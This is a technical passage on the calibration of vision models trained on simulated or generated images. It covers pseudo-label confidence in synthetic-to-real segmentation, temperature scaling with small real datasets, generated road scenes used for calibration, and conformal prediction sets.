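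The rise in recall is still valuable, because a planner cannot respond to a truck that the detector misses. But the generated trucks all derive from a few real examples, and the detector's confidence in real trucks could be too high or too low. Su and colleagues found that classifiers remain too confident on subtypes missing from their training data, and the detector might make the same error on a truck with an unusual load. It may also give real trucks low confidence because most of its examples were generated.

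Checking the detector's calibration would mean grouping its boxes for the rare truck by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its precision on real footage. Even with 50 boxes in a group, a precision near one half would have an uncertainty of about seven percentage points. Cheng and colleagues note that often fewer than five of their clips contained a given rare object, so the real footage needed for this check is as scarce as the footage the generated clips were meant to supply.

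## Pseudo-label confidence in synthetic-to-real segmentation

Labeled real footage is scarce, so many segmentation methods use unlabeled footage, which is easier to collect, to narrow the gap between simulated and real streets. They train a network on simulated scenes and then on its own predictions for real ones. The network's confidence determines how much each prediction counts, so poor calibration can distort the training.

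The standard test uses GTAV, a set of 24,966 images from Grand Theft Auto V in which the game supplies a class for every pixel. Networks train on these labeled images and on the Cityscapes training photographs without their labels. Researchers test them on the Cityscapes validation photographs, using 19 classes such as road, sidewalk and car. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The score for each class is the number of pixels in both the predicted and true regions divided by the number in either, and mIoU is the average over the classes.

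*AUGCAL* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the HRDA design scores 53.0 when trained on GTAV alone, compared with about 81 for an equivalent network trained on labeled real photographs. Adding unlabeled real photographs raises HRDA's score to 75.6, closing about four fifths of the gap.

### The self-training loop

Most current methods use two copies of the network, a student and a teacher:

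1. Train the student on simulated images with the game's labels.
2. Run the teacher on an unlabeled real image. For each pixel, the most probable class becomes the pseudo-label, and its probability is the confidence.
3. Use the confidence to keep, discard or weight the pseudo-labels.
4. Train the student on simulated images with true labels and on real images with pseudo-labels. The student usually sees a distorted or partly masked version of the real image, while the teacher sees the original.
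5. Move the teacher's weights $\phi$ slightly toward the student's weights $\theta$, then return to step 2.

The last step updates the teacher's weights $\phi$ as an exponential moving average of the student's weights $\theta$, $\phi \leftarrow \alpha\phi + (1-\alpha)\theta$. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.999$, so the teacher would need about 1,000 steps to close 63% of the gap to a fixed student. This averages out errors that the student makes in only a few batches, but errors it keeps making still reach the teacher.

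Step 3 varies between methods. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau, 2026) starts from a common recipe that discards every pixel with a confidence below 0.968. HRDA instead multiplies the loss for the whole image by the share of its pixels that pass a threshold. If 80% of the pixels pass, every pseudo-label in the image gets a weight of 0.8, including those below the threshold.

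### How a confident mistake survives

Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that adapted networks can label real sidewalk as road, and fence as wall, with very high confidence. If the teacher gives a sidewalk pixel a probability of 0.97 for "road" and 0.02 for "sidewalk", the pixel passes the 0.968 threshold and becomes a training example for "road". The student's loss on it is $-\log p(\text{road})$, which falls only as the student becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The teacher then drifts the same way. The simulated sidewalks in each batch pull in the other direction, but the mistake arose because they look different from real ones.

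Confidence filtering can also raise the proportion of wrong labels. Suppose an early teacher labels 100 real sidewalk pixels. With high confidence, it labels 30 as road and 20 as sidewalk. It labels the other 50 with low confidence, but mostly correctly. Filtering removes those 50, so 30 of the 50 remaining labels are wrong, and the student trains on more "road" than "sidewalk" labels for real sidewalks.

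This cycle, known as confirmation bias, still affects recent methods. *MC-PanDA++* (2026), which also separates individual objects such as neighboring cars, reports that student models in its baseline loop tend to deteriorate because the model repeatedly reinforces its own errors.

### AUGCAL's results

AUGCAL adds strong augmentation of the simulated images and a calibration loss to an existing adaptation method. The default augmentation, PASTA, splits an image into patterns of different fineness and randomly changes their strength, with larger changes for finer patterns. The calibration loss is the absolute value of the overconfidence gap, the difference between mean confidence and accuracy over a batch of augmented images. Because the loss uses batch averages, overconfidence on some predictions can cancel underconfidence on others.

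The researchers tested AUGCAL with two adaptation methods, EntMin and HRDA, each combined with MIC. EntMin skips the pseudo-labels and directly rewards confident predictions on real images, while HRDA uses the loop above. MIC hides patches of real images and trains the student to match the teacher's labels for the full image. The next table gives results on Cityscapes for two network designs. Each middle cell shows the score without AUGCAL, then with it.

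| Network | Adaptation method | mIoU | ECE | Mean confidence on wrong pixels, with AUGCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAFormer | EntMin + MIC | 65.71 / 70.31 | 5.34% / 3.43% | 82.8% |
| DAFormer | HRDA + MIC | 75.56 / 75.90 | 2.86% / 2.45% | 88.3% |
| DeepLabv2 | EntMin + MIC | 47.77 / 49.96 | 4.93% / 3.21% | 74.3% |
| DeepLabv2 | HRDA + MIC | 64.05 / 63.95 | 3.52% / 2.55% | 84.1% |

ECE fell in all four cases, and mIoU rose or stayed about the same. The last column is the study's measure of overconfidence, the average confidence over wrong predictions only:

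$$\text{OC} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat{P} \mid \hat{Y} \neq Y\bigr]$$

AUGCAL hardly changed the network's mean confidence on its wrong predictions (OC). For EntMin with DAFormer, OC went from 82.83% to 82.80%.

Methods that adapted better were more confident in their mistakes. With DeepLabv2 and without AUGCAL, overconfidence on misclassified pixels (OC) was 75.8% for EntMin and 86.5% for HRDA, although HRDA had the higher mIoU and the lower ECE. A method can have lower ECE but higher OC because ECE covers all pixels, most of which are classified correctly, while OC covers only the errors.

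OC must also be interpreted carefully, because a perfectly calibrated network that gave every pixel a confidence of 0.95 would have an OC of 95%. OC can also rise without any pixel's confidence changing, if better adaptation corrects mostly low-confidence errors and leaves the high-confidence ones. In practice, it is more useful to know whether low confidence indicates errors. The study measures this with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if discarding the least confident pixels first works no better than discarding pixels at random, and 100 if it removes all the errors first. AUGCAL raised the ratio from 45.9 to 62.7 for EntMin with DAFormer, but only from 68.9 to 70.4 for HRDA.

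For EntMin with DAFormer, augmentation alone raised mIoU to 67.6 and the calibration loss alone raised it to 68.7. Combining them did better than either alone. The choice of components matters more for HRDA, the stronger method. Replacing PASTA with RandAugment, which randomly changes properties such as contrast and brightness, lowered the mIoU of HRDA with AUGCAL from 75.9 to 74.1. Replacing the calibration loss with a margin-based one lowered it to 71.2.

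These low ECE figures also depend on how the study averages. It computes ECE for each image and then averages over images, so classes that fill most of a street scene, such as road, dominate the result. *DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) computes ECE for each class and then averages over classes. Its MIC network had nearly the same mIoU (75.5) but an ECE of 10.4%, more than three times as high. Separate training runs could explain part of the difference, but the main reason is likely that networks are much worse calibrated on rare classes.

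### A bound on calibration error in real images

AUGCAL's two components come from a short derivation. Let $L(x, y) \ge 0$ be a calibration loss for image $x$ with label $y$, and let $P_S$ and $P_T$ be the distributions of simulated and real images. The weight $w(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x)$ is large for images that are more common in reality than in the simulation. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_T[L] = \mathbb{E}_S[w L] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]\;\mathbb{E}_S[L^2]} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_S[w^2] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_S[L^2]$$

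The first term on the right is half the exponential of a Rényi divergence and grows with the distance between the two domains. Augmentation is meant to shrink it. The second term is the calibration error on simulated images, which the calibration loss is meant to reduce.

The sum is too loose a bound to predict an actual error. Suppose $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ is 4 and the calibration loss on simulated images is about 0.05, so that $\mathbb{E}_S[L^2]$ is 0.0025. The square-root form then limits the real calibration error to 0.10, while the sum limits it to 2.0, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. The distance term would contribute 0.5 even if the two domains were identical, and it would be infinite if some real images could not occur in the simulation.

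The method also does not fully match the bound. The bound uses a loss for each image, while AUGCAL's calibration loss compares averages over a batch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked the distance with another measure, the maximum mean discrepancy between a trained network's features, which PASTA lowered from 5.80 to 5.21, or about 10%. The derivation is best read as a reason to try both components, since the evidence that they help comes from the experiments.

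### The premise of shared label probabilities

The first equality in the bound holds only if the same image has the same label probabilities in both domains, $P_T(y \mid x) = P_S(y \mid x)$. Without this premise, the weight becomes

$$w(x, y) = \frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)} \cdot \frac{P_T(y \mid x)}{P_S(y \mid x)}$$

and nobody can estimate the second factor without labeled real images.

The premise is fairly safe for a game engine, which records what it has drawn, but datasets can define classes differently. *A Framework for Low-Effort Training Data Generation for Urban Semantic Segmentation* (2025) standardizes class definitions across datasets as part of a method that turns simulated scenes into realistic training images.

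The premise fails more clearly for generated images. When generated classes are narrower than real ones, as in the wolf-and-dog example, the second term of the bound can be zero while the real error is not. Reweighting the images cannot fix this, because the generated images near the boundary between classes have the wrong mix of labels. Consistently mislabeled images, like those for "drake", cause the same failure.

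### Changing which pseudo-labels count

A single high confidence threshold mostly keeps pixels from easy classes, so the student gets few examples of the hard ones. The simplest remedy is a separate threshold for each class. *Vision-Language-Guided Pseudo-Labels for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation for Waste Sorting* (2026) traces this idea to class-balanced self-training, which combined confidence thresholds with balancing between classes. Lower thresholds for hard classes add examples but admit more errors. They cannot help with sidewalk that the teacher labels as road with high confidence, because the threshold for road applies to those pixels.

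Raising the threshold does not reliably remove such errors either. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Domain Object Detection via Multi-Granularity Confidence Alignment based Mean Teacher*, found that the precision of a detector's pseudo-labels on a new domain did not improve with confidence, while recall fell sharply. They trained the detector to estimate how much evidence supports each class score, and discarded predictions with too little evidence even if their confidence was high. Together with two other changes to the training loop, this gave an mAP of 55.9 on Foggy Cityscapes, 4.7 points above the previous best. Because the same network produces the evidence estimate, the estimate may be wrong on the same inputs as the class scores.

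A second model can supply independent evidence. Cheon and colleagues use the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines regions without naming them. Within each region, they select the pixels whose top probability exceeds the second-highest by more than 0.99. If these pixels all have the same pseudo-label, the whole region gets it. Otherwise, the pixels keep their original labels. Together with another addition based on the pretrained model DINOv3, this raised mIoU by 1.3 points on the GTAV test. Using SAM this way can correct ragged outlines and stray pixels, but if the teacher confidently labels a stretch of sidewalk as road, the selected pixels all have the same wrong label, and the error spreads to the rest of the region.

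Discarding pixels may not be necessary. *Continuous Foundation-Guided Pseudo-Label Weighting for Breast Ultrasound Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that selecting pixels with the help of a frozen pretrained model did not consistently beat training on all of them. Its method keeps all pixels and uses the pretrained model only to weight them.

### Softening the pseudo-labels

Another option is to train the student on the teacher's full probabilities instead of its top class. A pixel that the teacher rates 0.6 road and 0.4 sidewalk would keep those values as its label. When Li and colleagues did this with the DAFormer adaptation method, ECE fell from 0.126 to 0.086, but mIoU also fell, from 68.3 to 61.3.

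They argue that perfectly calibrated soft labels would work as well as hard ones, so the drop with soft labels must come from poor calibration. This would follow if the loop sampled each hard label from the predicted probabilities. But it always takes the top class, which turns a probability of 0.6 into 1, so the two kinds of label would differ even with perfect calibration. This may also explain the higher ECE with hard labels, since they push the student toward certainty on pixels where the teacher was unsure.

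DA-Cal, their method, softens each pixel by a different amount. A small extra network assigns every pixel its own temperature, the number that divides the scores before softmax. It learns these temperatures without real labels:

1. Make a temporary copy of the student and train it for one step on the softened labels.
2. Test the copy on images that combine regions of simulated and real scenes. The simulated parts have true labels and the real parts have hard pseudo-labels.
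3. Adjust the temperatures in the direction that lowers the loss on this test.

The student then trains on both hard and softened labels. The table gives the class-averaged ECE on Cityscapes for four adaptation methods.

| Adaptation method | GTAV only | Adapted | Adapted with DA-Cal | Trained on labeled real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACS | 0.294 | 0.229 | 0.097 | 0.093 |
| DAFormer | 0.210 | 0.126 | 0.058 | 0.063 |
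| MIC | 0.181 | 0.104 | 0.046 | 0.059 |
| DiDA | 0.181 | 0.091 | 0.041 | 0.059 |

Adaptation lowered ECE by between a fifth and a half in every row. Self-training therefore improves average calibration over training on simulated images alone, though it can make the remaining mistakes more confident. DA-Cal then roughly halved the remaining ECE and raised mIoU by 0.8 to 1.6 points for the three methods with reported scores. It did less well starting from SYNTHIA, another simulated dataset, where MIC's ECE fell from 0.167 to 0.082, still above the 0.059 of the network trained on real labels. The test in step 2 also has a weakness, because it treats the hard pseudo-labels as correct. When the teacher confidently labels sidewalk as road, the test favors temperatures that preserve the mistake.

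### Training on generated road scenes

Diffusion models can produce more varied street scenes than a game can, but the labels for those scenes are less exact. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Need Perfect Data?*, used a diffusion model to generate images from the label maps of an existing dataset. They then trained networks on the original and generated images together, with no images from the test domains. Thin structures and outlines in the generated images often did not line up with the label maps. The networks made more errors near object boundaries than inside objects, and the difference grew in bad weather and at night.

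Their remedy does the opposite of a confidence filter. At boundary pixels, it gives more weight in the loss to predictions with higher entropy. This is reasonable when the labels come from a map and are only slightly displaced, but in a self-training loop the same rule would give the most weight to the teacher's least reliable guesses. Combined with two other changes, the remedy improved mIoU by 2.4 points on ACDC, a set of driving photographs in bad weather and at night, and by 2.6 points on the nighttime set Dark Zurich.

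Driving world models have a similar fault. *NRSeg* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2025) used them to generate training images for a network that turns camera views into a map of the road seen from above. The generated roads drifted from the layouts meant to control them, and the images were less useful than the original street photographs. *NRSeg* ran a general segmentation model on each generated image, compared the road it found with the road expected from the label, and adjusted the training loss according to how well the two matched.

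Both studies mainly report accuracy, so the effect on confidence has to be inferred. Random displacement should lower confidence near edges, as random label errors do. But if a generator always draws poles too thin, the network could learn to label a strip of sky "pole" with high confidence.

### Large pretrained backbones

Since about 2024, many segmentation methods have started from DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabeled real images, which reduces the need for pseudo-labels. In *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025) trained such a network on GTAV and tested it on Cityscapes. It scored 71.8 without real images, 73.6 with real images labeled once by a frozen network, and 79.8 with a modern self-training loop. With three simulated datasets instead of one, it scored 79.7 without real images and 81.5 with the loop, so self-training added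 1.8 points instead of 8.0. The study did not measure calibration.

The available calibration results for DINOv2 come from semi-supervised training, where the labeled and unlabeled images are real photographs from the same dataset. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich, 2025) compares UniMatchV2, a leading self-training method, with the same network trained only on the labeled images. On Cityscapes, UniMatchV2 had the higher mIoU, but the network without self-training was better calibrated in most cases. In one picture, UniMatchV2 predicted several people in an unlabeled area with little uncertainty, while the other network's predictions there were noisy but marked as uncertain. Self-training can therefore harm calibration even without a domain gap.

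In *CW-BASS v2*, Tarubinga (2026) found that a DINOv2 teacher had a confidence of at least 0.95 on 98% of pixels in Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. An older ResNet-50 teacher reached that level on only 53%. The DINOv2 teacher was also better calibrated overall, with an ECE of 0.007 compared with 0.024, but it was clearly overconfident on the few pixels below 0.95. When confidence is high on almost every pixel, a threshold that adapts to the teacher's confidence accepts nearly every pseudo-label. This adaptive threshold gave an mIoU of 82.3, compared with 87.4 for a fixed threshold of 0.95.

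On ADE20K, a more varied dataset, only 89.3% of the pixels above the threshold had the right label, and the adaptive rule did 1.5 points better in a single run. Tarubinga's method therefore measures how accurate the confident pixels are before choosing a rule. The measurement has to use held-out images, because the same teacher appeared to be right 98.4% of the time on the training images. In the GTAV task, the only labeled images to hold out are simulated, and a teacher's accuracy on those can be a poor guide to its accuracy on real streets.

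## Recalibrating with a small set of real images

Recalibrating on a few hundred labeled real images can remove much of a model's overconfidence without retraining. The standard method, temperature scaling, changes a model's confidence but not its answers.

### Fitting the temperature

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's class scores by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. The new confidence is

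$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence in every prediction, and one below 1 raises it. Dividing the scores by a positive temperature keeps them in the same order, so the top prediction and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear adjustment of the scores always does this.

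The fitting procedure is short:

1. Run the trained network on labeled images that it did not train on, and save the scores.
2. Find the $T$ that gives the lowest average loss, $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p_T(y_i \mid x_i)$, where $p_T$ is the scaled probability and $y_i$ the true label.
3. Divide all future scores by this $T$.

The loss is convex in $1/T$, so a simple search finds the minimum. Guo and colleagues report that the search takes a fraction of a second. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) proposes choosing $T$ so that mean confidence equals accuracy on the held-out images, which sets the overconfidence gap to zero.

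In the wolf-and-dog example, fitting $T$ on enough real photographs gives $T = 4$. Dividing the model's score of $8x$, learned from overly typical images, by 4 gives the correct $2x$.

A single temperature still cannot correct the confidence on huskies, the subtype that the generator never produces. Fitting on real photographs that include huskies gives a temperature of about 5.5 and a mean confidence of 0.80 for every group. This confidence almost matches the overall accuracy of 0.81, but the classifier is right on only 16% of huskies.

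### Why the held-out images must be real

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy on the held-out images. The wolf-and-dog classifier is already perfectly calibrated on new generated images, so fitting the temperature on those would give $T = 1$ and leave its overconfidence gap of 0.12 on real photographs unchanged.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that temperature scaling can worsen calibration on real images when the temperature is fitted on simulated ones. They used VisDA, a benchmark with about 152,000 simulated and 55,000 real images in 12 classes. They trained a ViT-B on 80% of the simulated images, with unlabeled real images for adaptation, and fitted the temperature on the other 20%, about 30,000 images. For the network trained with AUGCAL, their calibration method, temperature scaling raised ECE on real images from 0.072 to 0.080 and mean confidence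 on wrong predictions from 87.6% to 92.8%. Fitting on strongly augmented simulated images gave almost the same result.

Since confidence on the same errors went up, the fitted temperature must have been below 1, probably because the network made few mistakes on simulated images, so higher confidence lowered the loss there. VisDA's simulated images come from a graphics engine, but the same could happen with generated images. For example, the Qwen-Image classifier correctly classified nearly all new images from its own generator but few real photographs.

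Using too few real images can cause a similar problem. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the network classifies every held-out image correctly, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so the fit pushes every confidence toward 1. A classifier with 98% accuracy has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 images. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring $T \ge 1$ or adding a little smoothing to the fit. Requiring $T \ge 1$ would prevent the fit from correcting an underconfident model such as ConvNeXt.

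### How many real images are enough

With $n$ images and a true accuracy of $a$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. The table gives errors in percentage points, using the wolf-and-dog classifier's 84% accuracy and ten bins of equal size.

| Real images | Standard error, overall accuracy | Images per bin | Standard error, each bin | ECE measured for a perfectly calibrated model |
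|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.6 | 20 | 8.2 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 100 | 3.7 | 0.029 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.009 |

Small samples bias ECE upward, as the last column shows. Each bin's measured accuracy is too high or too low by chance, and ECE adds up the absolute differences between accuracy and confidence, so these errors do not cancel. The column uses an accuracy of 84% for every bin. Accuracy varies less by chance in bins where it is near 100%, so the bias is usually a little lower, about 0.05 for 200 images in the wolf-and-dog example.

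With 200 images, the overconfidence gap is a better measure than ECE. A gap of 0.12 would be easy to detect because it is more than four times the standard error of 0.026. Detecting a gap of 0.03 would take 1,000 images or more. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) also reports the Brier score, which does not require binning.

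Fitting the temperature takes fewer images than measuring ECE. Mattei and Loureiro show that the curvature of the loss equals the average variance of the class scores under the model's own probabilities, and this gives the uncertainty in $T$. In the wolf-and-dog example, one standard error in either direction covers these ranges around the correct value of 4:

- **20 images:** 2.8 to 7.1
- **200 images:** 3.5 to 4.6
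- **1,000 images:** 3.8 to 4.3

With 200 images, an error of this size in $T$ changes mean confidence by about two points, which is small compared with the original 12-point gap.

Image-text models may need even fewer. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 such models and found that their ECE stopped improving after 40 to 50 calibration images, even on datasets with hundreds of classes. The calibration images did not need to show the same classes as the test images. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) helps to explain this, as it found that the best temperature for a given CLIP model was about the same across prompts and test datasets, around 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another.

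### One temperature or many parameters

More flexible methods can correct more complicated errors, but they need more data:

- **Per-class temperatures** fit a separate $T$ for each class. With 200 images and ten classes, each temperature would depend on 20 images and be as uncertain as in the first line of the list above.
- **Vector scaling** gives each class its own weight and offset.
- **Matrix scaling** also lets the score of each class affect the others. For 200 classes it has 40,200 parameters.
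- **Histogram binning** replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured in its bin.
- **Isotonic regression** fits a rising staircase that converts old confidences to new ones.

Guo and colleagues compared most of these methods on networks trained on real images. The table gives ECE on test images.

| Network and dataset | Classes | Held-out images | Before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram | Isotonic |
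|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.255 | 0.027 | 0.050 |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 200 | 2,897 | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.211 | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 1,000 | 25,000 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.022 | did not converge | 0.045 | 0.052 |

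On CIFAR-10, with 500 held-out images per class, all the methods worked about equally well. On the bird dataset, with about 14 per class, matrix scaling more than doubled the original error. Mattei and Loureiro note that later work made matrix scaling competitive by penalizing large adjustments. Histogram binning and isotonic regression treat each class separately in this comparison, so they can also change the top prediction and lower accuracy.

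Isotonic regression and spline fitting can beat temperature scaling when there is enough data. Hekler and colleagues fitted versions that leave the top prediction unchanged on about 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and got lower ECE than with temperature scaling for all six networks. But on their medical datasets, temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable. With a few hundred real images, fitting a single temperature is the sensible default.

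### When the deployed images differ from the small real set

Suppose a developer fits the temperature for the wolf-and-dog classifier on clear photographs but then uses the classifier in fog, which moves the class averages from −1 and +1 to −0.5 and +0.5. Accuracy falls to 69%, and the correct temperature rises to 8. Without scaling, the overconfidence gap in fog would be about 0.25. The temperature of 4 fitted on clear photographs still reduces it to about 0.10.

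CLIP models keep much of this benefit in practice. Tu and colleagues (2023) fitted temperatures on half of the ImageNet validation set and tested the models on shifted images. Scaling lowered the CLIP models' ECE even on ImageNet-A, where the other models showed no clear improvement. In the 2024 study, which included ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the average ECE after scaling was 0.05 for image-text models and 0.15 for ImageNet classifiers.

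Hekler and colleagues found that scaling can also worsen the calibration of newer classifiers. At the two heaviest levels of image corruption, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. For ConvNeXt, it lowered ECE on ImageNet-V2 but raised it on ImageNet-A. Both networks are underconfident on ordinary photographs, so scaling raises their confidence, and they then become overconfident on shifted images. ResNet and ViT improved on both test sets, though less on ImageNet-A. SynResNet50 and SynViT-B, the supervised models trained only on generated images, share these older designs and are probably overconfident, so they are more likely to benefit from scaling.

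Roschewitz and colleagues tested whether adding a few images unrelated to the task to the calibration set makes recalibration more robust. They trained 420 models on eight datasets with realistic shifts, such as new hospital scanners, and added photographs of textures numbering about 10% of the ordinary calibration set. For single models, this improved calibration on shifted images across the datasets. Plain temperature scaling with the textures did at least as well as a method designed for shifts. Textures belong to none of the classes, so they probably raise the fitted temperature, which would also explain why calibration on unshifted images often got worse.

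The textures often worsened the calibration of three-model ensembles. Under shift, the best approach was to fit a separate temperature for each model before averaging their predictions, without using the textures. With every recalibration method tested, networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

None of these studies recalibrated classifiers trained only on generated images, so applying their findings to such classifiers is an inference. In Su and colleagues' experiment, no single temperature suited both familiar and unseen subtypes, which is a reason for caution.

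### Generated road scenes as calibration data

Generated images can help calibrate a model trained on real ones. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, ECCV 2024) tested this with 40 segmentation networks trained only on real Cityscapes photographs. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to turn Cityscapes label maps into street scenes, then added phrases such as "in snow" or "in night" to the prompts. The label maps also served as the correct answers. They used no real images of the new conditions to make the scenes.

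For each network and condition, they fitted one temperature on the generated scenes and measured ECE on real photographs of the same condition. They also checked whether the networks' mIoU on generated scenes predicted their mIoU on real ones better than their Cityscapes scores did. The table gives both results, with correlations across the 40 networks.

| Condition | Networks with lower ECE after scaling | Correlation with real mIoU: Cityscapes | Correlation with real mIoU: generated scenes |
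|---|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | 72.5% | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Fog | 92.5% | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Rain | 100% | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Snow | 95% | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Night | 90% | 0.39 | 0.85 |

Scaling on generated scenes improved calibration for most networks in every condition, though less than scaling on real photographs of that condition. On Indian roads, more than a quarter of the networks were no better calibrated afterward. The generated scenes were most useful for comparing networks in rain, snow and at night, where Cityscapes scores predict performance poorly. About 500 generated images were enough for a stable comparison. A larger generator, SDXL, raised the correlation to 0.89 for fog and 0.93 for Indian roads but did not improve it for snow or night.

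Generated scenes can rank the networks well, as a high correlation indicates, without predicting their actual scores. For example, SETR had an mIoU of 61.7 on real snow and 46.5 on generated snow, while MobileNet had 36.6 and 34.4. A developer could use the generated scenes to choose between the two networks but not to decide whether either is safe enough.

The same study also tested how well networks detect unusual objects, using Cityscapes photographs to which Stable Diffusion had added objects from unknown classes. It compared the networks' detection scores on these pictures with their scores on real photographs of unusual objects on roads. The correlations were mostly around 0.8 for 656 pictures that people had picked for realism, and ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for all 23,040 pictures.

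Realism mattered much less when the pictures were used for training. The researchers added them to the training data of RbA, a method for detecting unknown objects, and tested it on the real photographs. With the smaller of two networks, FPR@95 (the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of unusual pixels) fell from 11.8% to 8.1% with the selected pictures and to 8.2% with all of them. Pasting in real objects from the COCO photo collection instead lowered it to 8.5%, so the generator was not essential.

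### Sets of labels with a guaranteed hit rate

Split conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one label with a confidence. The developer chooses a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, such as 0.1, and needs $n$ labeled real images that the model did not train on. The method has three steps:

1. For each image, compute the score $s_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i)$, which is high when the model gives the true label a low probability.
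2. Sort the scores and let the threshold $\hat{s}$ be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest.
3. For a new image $x$, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\,k : 1 - p(k \mid x) \le \hat{s}\,\}$$

If the new image comes from the same source as the $n$ images, the set contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, because the new image's score is equally likely to fall at any rank among all $n+1$ scores. With 200 images and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 181st smallest score, and the guaranteed probability is 181/201, just over 90%. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets. For any one set of 200 images, the actual hit rate typically differs from 90% by about two percentage points.

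The guarantee does not require calibrated probabilities. In the wolf-and-dog example without huskies, scores of $2x$ and $8x$ give the same sets. Pictures with $x$ between −0.28 and 0.28, about 14% of the total, get both labels, and the rest get one. But the calibration images have to be real. A threshold fitted on generated images would give a hit rate of only 74% on real photographs, and one fitted on clear photographs would give 78% in the fog described above.

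An average guarantee can also hide a low hit rate on rare cases. When the real calibration images include huskies, the hit rate is 90% overall, but 93% for the other animals and 30% for huskies. Setting a separate threshold for each class guarantees a 90% hit rate for dogs as a whole, but the hit rate for huskies is still only 39%.

A separate threshold for huskies would raise their hit rate to 90%. But because huskies look exactly like wolves in this example, the sets for nine in ten wolf pictures would then also include "dog". The developer would need at least nine labeled husky photographs, since with fewer the 90% rule puts every label in every set. A developer who does not know that the generator leaves out huskies would have no reason to collect those photographs.
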